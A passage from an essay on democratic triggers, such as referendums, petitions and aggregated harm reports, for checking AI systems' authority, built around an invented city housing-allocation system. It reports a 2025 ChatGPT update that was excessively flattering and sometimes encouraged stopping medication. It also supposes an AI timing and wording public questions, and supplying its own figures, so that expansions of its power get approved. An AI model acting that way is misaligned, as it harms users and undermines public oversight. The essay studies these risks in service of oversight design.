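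Some evidence already exists on AI systems that stop to ask, but it concerns single users, not publics. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people worked with Claude Code, its programming agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it work without approving each action, doing so in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for newer users.

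On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have been stopping at the right moments.

The data support having both kinds of trigger, since an agent can notice ambiguities that its user has missed and the user can catch the agent's mistakes. But a programmer can interrupt an agent in a second and usually suffers if the work goes wrong, whereas a public has to organise before it can intervene. An AI system that asks sensible questions about code might also be a poor judge of when to ask about its own powers.

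An AI system might also help write the rules that limit its own authority. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude, lists several Claude models among its contributors. This is not necessarily improper, since a model may be able to point out unclear wording. But a system that helps draft such rules has part of the power to decide what gets asked, so somebody else should approve the text.

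### A city's housing applications

Imagine a city with 500,000 registered voters, where 20,000 people a year apply for subsidised housing. An AI system recommends who should get a home, and officials make the decisions. The city now wants the system to make the decisions itself.

Ovadya and colleagues see a strong case for democratic control of this kind of change, which has serious effects on people outside the organisation who cannot easily opt out. The example is invented, though, and the risks are inferred from how national authorities have behaved.

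In a top-down design, the system, or the housing office that runs it, decides whether to ask the public. It could wait for a month when waiting times had fallen, then ask whether applicants should get an answer in two days instead of six weeks. The question would not mention the transfer of authority, and the figures on waiting times would come from the system itself. Even a system that does not seek power might learn to ask only when approval was likely, if its developers trained it to get proposals approved.

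An independent electoral commission could write the question and set the date, and an auditor could check the figures. Neither would help if the AI system never called a referendum, so this design also needs to let someone else trigger one.

Under a mandatory design, city law would require a vote before an AI system could make final decisions on housing. The housing office could not avoid the vote by staying silent, but it could argue that officials still make the final decisions because they formally approve each one, even if they have only 30 seconds to read each file. The office would then be judging whether the condition for a vote had been met, much as Danish ministries judged whether the Lisbon Treaty transferred any powers.

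The office could also expand the system's authority in small steps. Suppose the law requires a vote on any change that raises the share of cases decided without an official by more than 10 percentage points. The office could raise the share by 9 points a year, from zero to 99% in 11 years, without holding a vote. The law should therefore measure the increase from the level that voters last approved. The second step would bring the total increase to 18 points and trigger a vote.

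An auditor with access to the system's records would have to decide whether officials were really making the decisions. The officials' rejection rate is useful evidence but hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking. The auditor could instead add deliberately wrong recommendations to the files, count how many the officials caught, and correct the rest before they affected anyone. Any applicant should be able to challenge the auditor's conclusion in court before the change takes effect, as Raymond Crotty did in Ireland.

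Under a minority trigger, a third of the city council could demand a vote even if the majority supported the change. This would be quick and would need no signatures. But these councillors would depend on the housing office for evidence, so they would need their own right to inspect the system and commission independent tests. The majority could also bargain with them to drop the demand.

Under a citizen-initiated design, residents could have any of three triggers. A rejective referendum would let them stop the change before it took effect. An abrogative referendum would let them reverse it after seeing the results. A popular initiative would let them write a different rule, for example that the system may approve applications but only a person may refuse one.

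Reversal would be the hardest to carry out. If the city had dismissed its housing officials, a vote to return the decisions to them would have little immediate effect. The city should have to keep enough trained staff to take over again, at least until the period for challenging the change ends.

The system could affect the petition too. It would hold applicants' contact details and might answer their questions about whether signing was worthwhile. Applicants could also fear that signing would hurt their chances of getting a home, even if it wouldn't. The electoral commission should therefore check the signatures, withhold the names from the housing office and have to meet fixed deadlines, as Venezuela's recall campaign showed. A court should be able to approve the petition if the commission does not.

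### Reports in place of signatures

The closest existing proposal to a signature threshold for AI systems is in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). People would report when they think a particular AI system has harmed them. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act if they met a certain condition. The design is partly based on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which is used to detect unusual numbers of similar reports.

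One of their examples, a bank's algorithm for approving loans, is close to the housing case. Applicants report suspected discrimination, and the administrator checks whether any group is harmed unusually often.

Suppose the city receives 200 complaints about the 20,000 housing applications, including 60 from a minority that made 2,000 of the applications. The minority's complaint rate is 3%, compared with 0.8% for everyone else. These complaints would not trigger a rule requiring 1,000 signatures, but they probably would trigger one that compared rates between groups. Comparing rates helps small groups, which may never have enough members to force a vote.

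Some groups may complain more readily than others, which would distort the comparison. If members of the minority were twice as likely to report the same problem, the real difference would be about half as large as it appears in the reports. The statistical method that Dai and colleagues discuss assumes a limit on how much reporting rates can vary, then tests the reports as they arrive while controlling the risk of a false alarm. Someone has to choose the assumed limit and the acceptable risk, and that choice can matter as much as the number of signatures a referendum law requires.

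A report also differs from a signature because a signatory asks for a vote, while someone who reports a bad experience may just want it fixed. In the loan example, enough reports lead to evidence for a possible discrimination case, and in another, about ChatGPT, they lead OpenAI to restore an earlier model. To make reporting a citizens' trigger, the city would have to add a rule that enough reports force a review, a suspension or a vote. This extension is an inference and not part of the proposal.

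Informal complaints have sometimes worked. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and in some cases it encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. But the company was free to ignore the complaints, and Dai and colleagues point out that flattery was unusually easy to turn into popular posts. A pattern of unfair housing refusals would probably attract less attention.

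Who administers the reports also matters. A developer knows most about its system and can change it quickly, but it can hide the findings. An outside charity is more independent but may lack data, money and the power to make the developer act. For the housing system, a public ombudsman with guaranteed funding and access to the records would avoid most of these problems. The ombudsman should also be able to suspend the system's new authority, because otherwise the reports could have no effect.

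### Forged and AI-prompted support

AI makes it easy to produce thousands of different complaints, each with a plausible story. Dai and colleagues worry about coordinated false reports, like the mass negative reviews some products get online. A rule like Facebook's, which counted comments, would be almost useless now unless somebody checked who wrote them.

The usual answer is proof of personhood, a way to show that each account belongs to a different human being. This is not quite enough for the housing petition, which also has to exclude people who live elsewhere. A system could check eligibility without revealing names as follows:

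1. The electoral commission sends every eligible resident a digital token for the petition, using a method that prevents it from knowing who holds which token.
2. Residents who support the petition submit their tokens.
3. A separate body counts the tokens and rejects any that somebody has already used.

The housing office could not identify the signatories, and a bot without a token could not sign. Because everyone is sent a token, having one reveals nothing about a person's views. But the method depends on an accurate register, and people could still sell their tokens or be pressured to use them.

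It also cannot stop AI from influencing real people. A resident might sign because a chatbot wrote an unusually persuasive message, or let an AI assistant sign every petition that matches their views. Persuasion alone is no reason to reject a signature, since campaigners have always tried to persuade people, but signing without the person's knowledge is different. The commission could ask signatories to confirm their support personally, but this step should be very easy, because confirmation rounds can also be used to obstruct a petition.

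A stricter rule seems reasonable for the system whose authority is at stake. The system should not contact people about the petition, and it should answer their questions only from a text the commission has approved. Even this may not be enough if residents' own assistants run on a model from the same developer. The commission would then need to test whether those assistants described the proposal fairly.

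### Who counts as the electorate

The housing applicants have the most to lose, but they make up a small part of the city. A petition requiring signatures from 5% of registered voters would need 25,000, more than the total number of applicants. A threshold of 5% of applicants would require only 1,000 signatures, and it would also include applicants who cannot vote in elections, such as some foreign residents.

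If applicants can trigger the vote, the city must still decide who can take part. If the whole city votes, homeowners who will never need subsidised housing could approve an unfair system because it saves them money. If only applicants vote, they could reject a good system that taxpayers would have to replace with a more expensive one. A possible compromise is to require a majority in each group before the system gains authority, and to let either group start a review. Requiring two majorities would make the change harder to approve, which seems acceptable for a decision that could seriously affect a minority.

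An AI model that people use around the world has no agreed register of voters. Dai and colleagues note that the affected population could include only users, or also their families and other people the system affects. Developers have chosen participants in very different ways. Anthropic consulted American adults with some familiarity with generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to be able to read English. Both choices are understandable for an experiment, but neither would produce a fair electorate for a binding global vote. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. An assembly chosen by lot avoids a worldwide ballot, but somebody still has to convene it and decide its subject.

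### Keeping up with a system that changes quickly

Slovenia voted on its intervention law almost seven months after parliament passed it. In that time, the housing system would make more than 11,000 decisions, and its developer might replace the model several times.

The Slovenian law was on hold throughout, so nobody had to undo it. Suspension would work for the housing system too, as long as it covered only the system's new authority. Officials could keep using its recommendations, and engineers could keep fixing errors. The city would lose some efficiency while it waited, but it could repair that loss more easily than thousands of wrongful refusals.

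Some decisions cannot wait for a referendum, such as where to house hundreds of families after a flood. The city could borrow from the Swiss rule on urgent laws and give the system temporary authority that lapses on a fixed date unless voters approve it. The council, not the system or the housing office, should decide whether there is an emergency.

Voters cannot approve each new version of a model because updates are too frequent. They could instead approve a list of permitted tasks and a maximum error rate. An independent tester would check every major update against these limits, and the city would need a new vote only to change them. This would give the tester a lot of power, so residents should be able to appeal its findings.

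### Current demands for public consent

The strongest recent demand for a public say concerns whether companies should build certain AI systems at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would remain until there was both broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

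Requiring public support before the ban could be lifted resembles a mandatory referendum, but the statement leaves open who would measure that support and how. If developers could measure it themselves, they might use a survey question worded in their favour. Failing to ask the public would keep the ban in place if it were already law, but would otherwise let development continue.

Polls suggest that many people would like more control over AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another in which half the voters thought AI was moving too fast. But polls, like developers' consultations, don't oblige the authorities to act.

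American voters have had more direct power over the buildings that AI systems run in. In November 2026 some of them voted on local ballot measures about data centres. Such measures can reach the ballot through a petition by residents or a referral by a council or county board. A petition lets residents challenge a project that their officials support. With a referral, officials choose to hold the vote, perhaps because they share residents' doubts or want to avoid blame for the decision, so only petitions are evidence that citizens can get a vote against the authorities' wishes. But local petitions are limited to matters that local governments control, such as land use, so residents may be able to stop a data centre but not the release of a model trained somewhere else.
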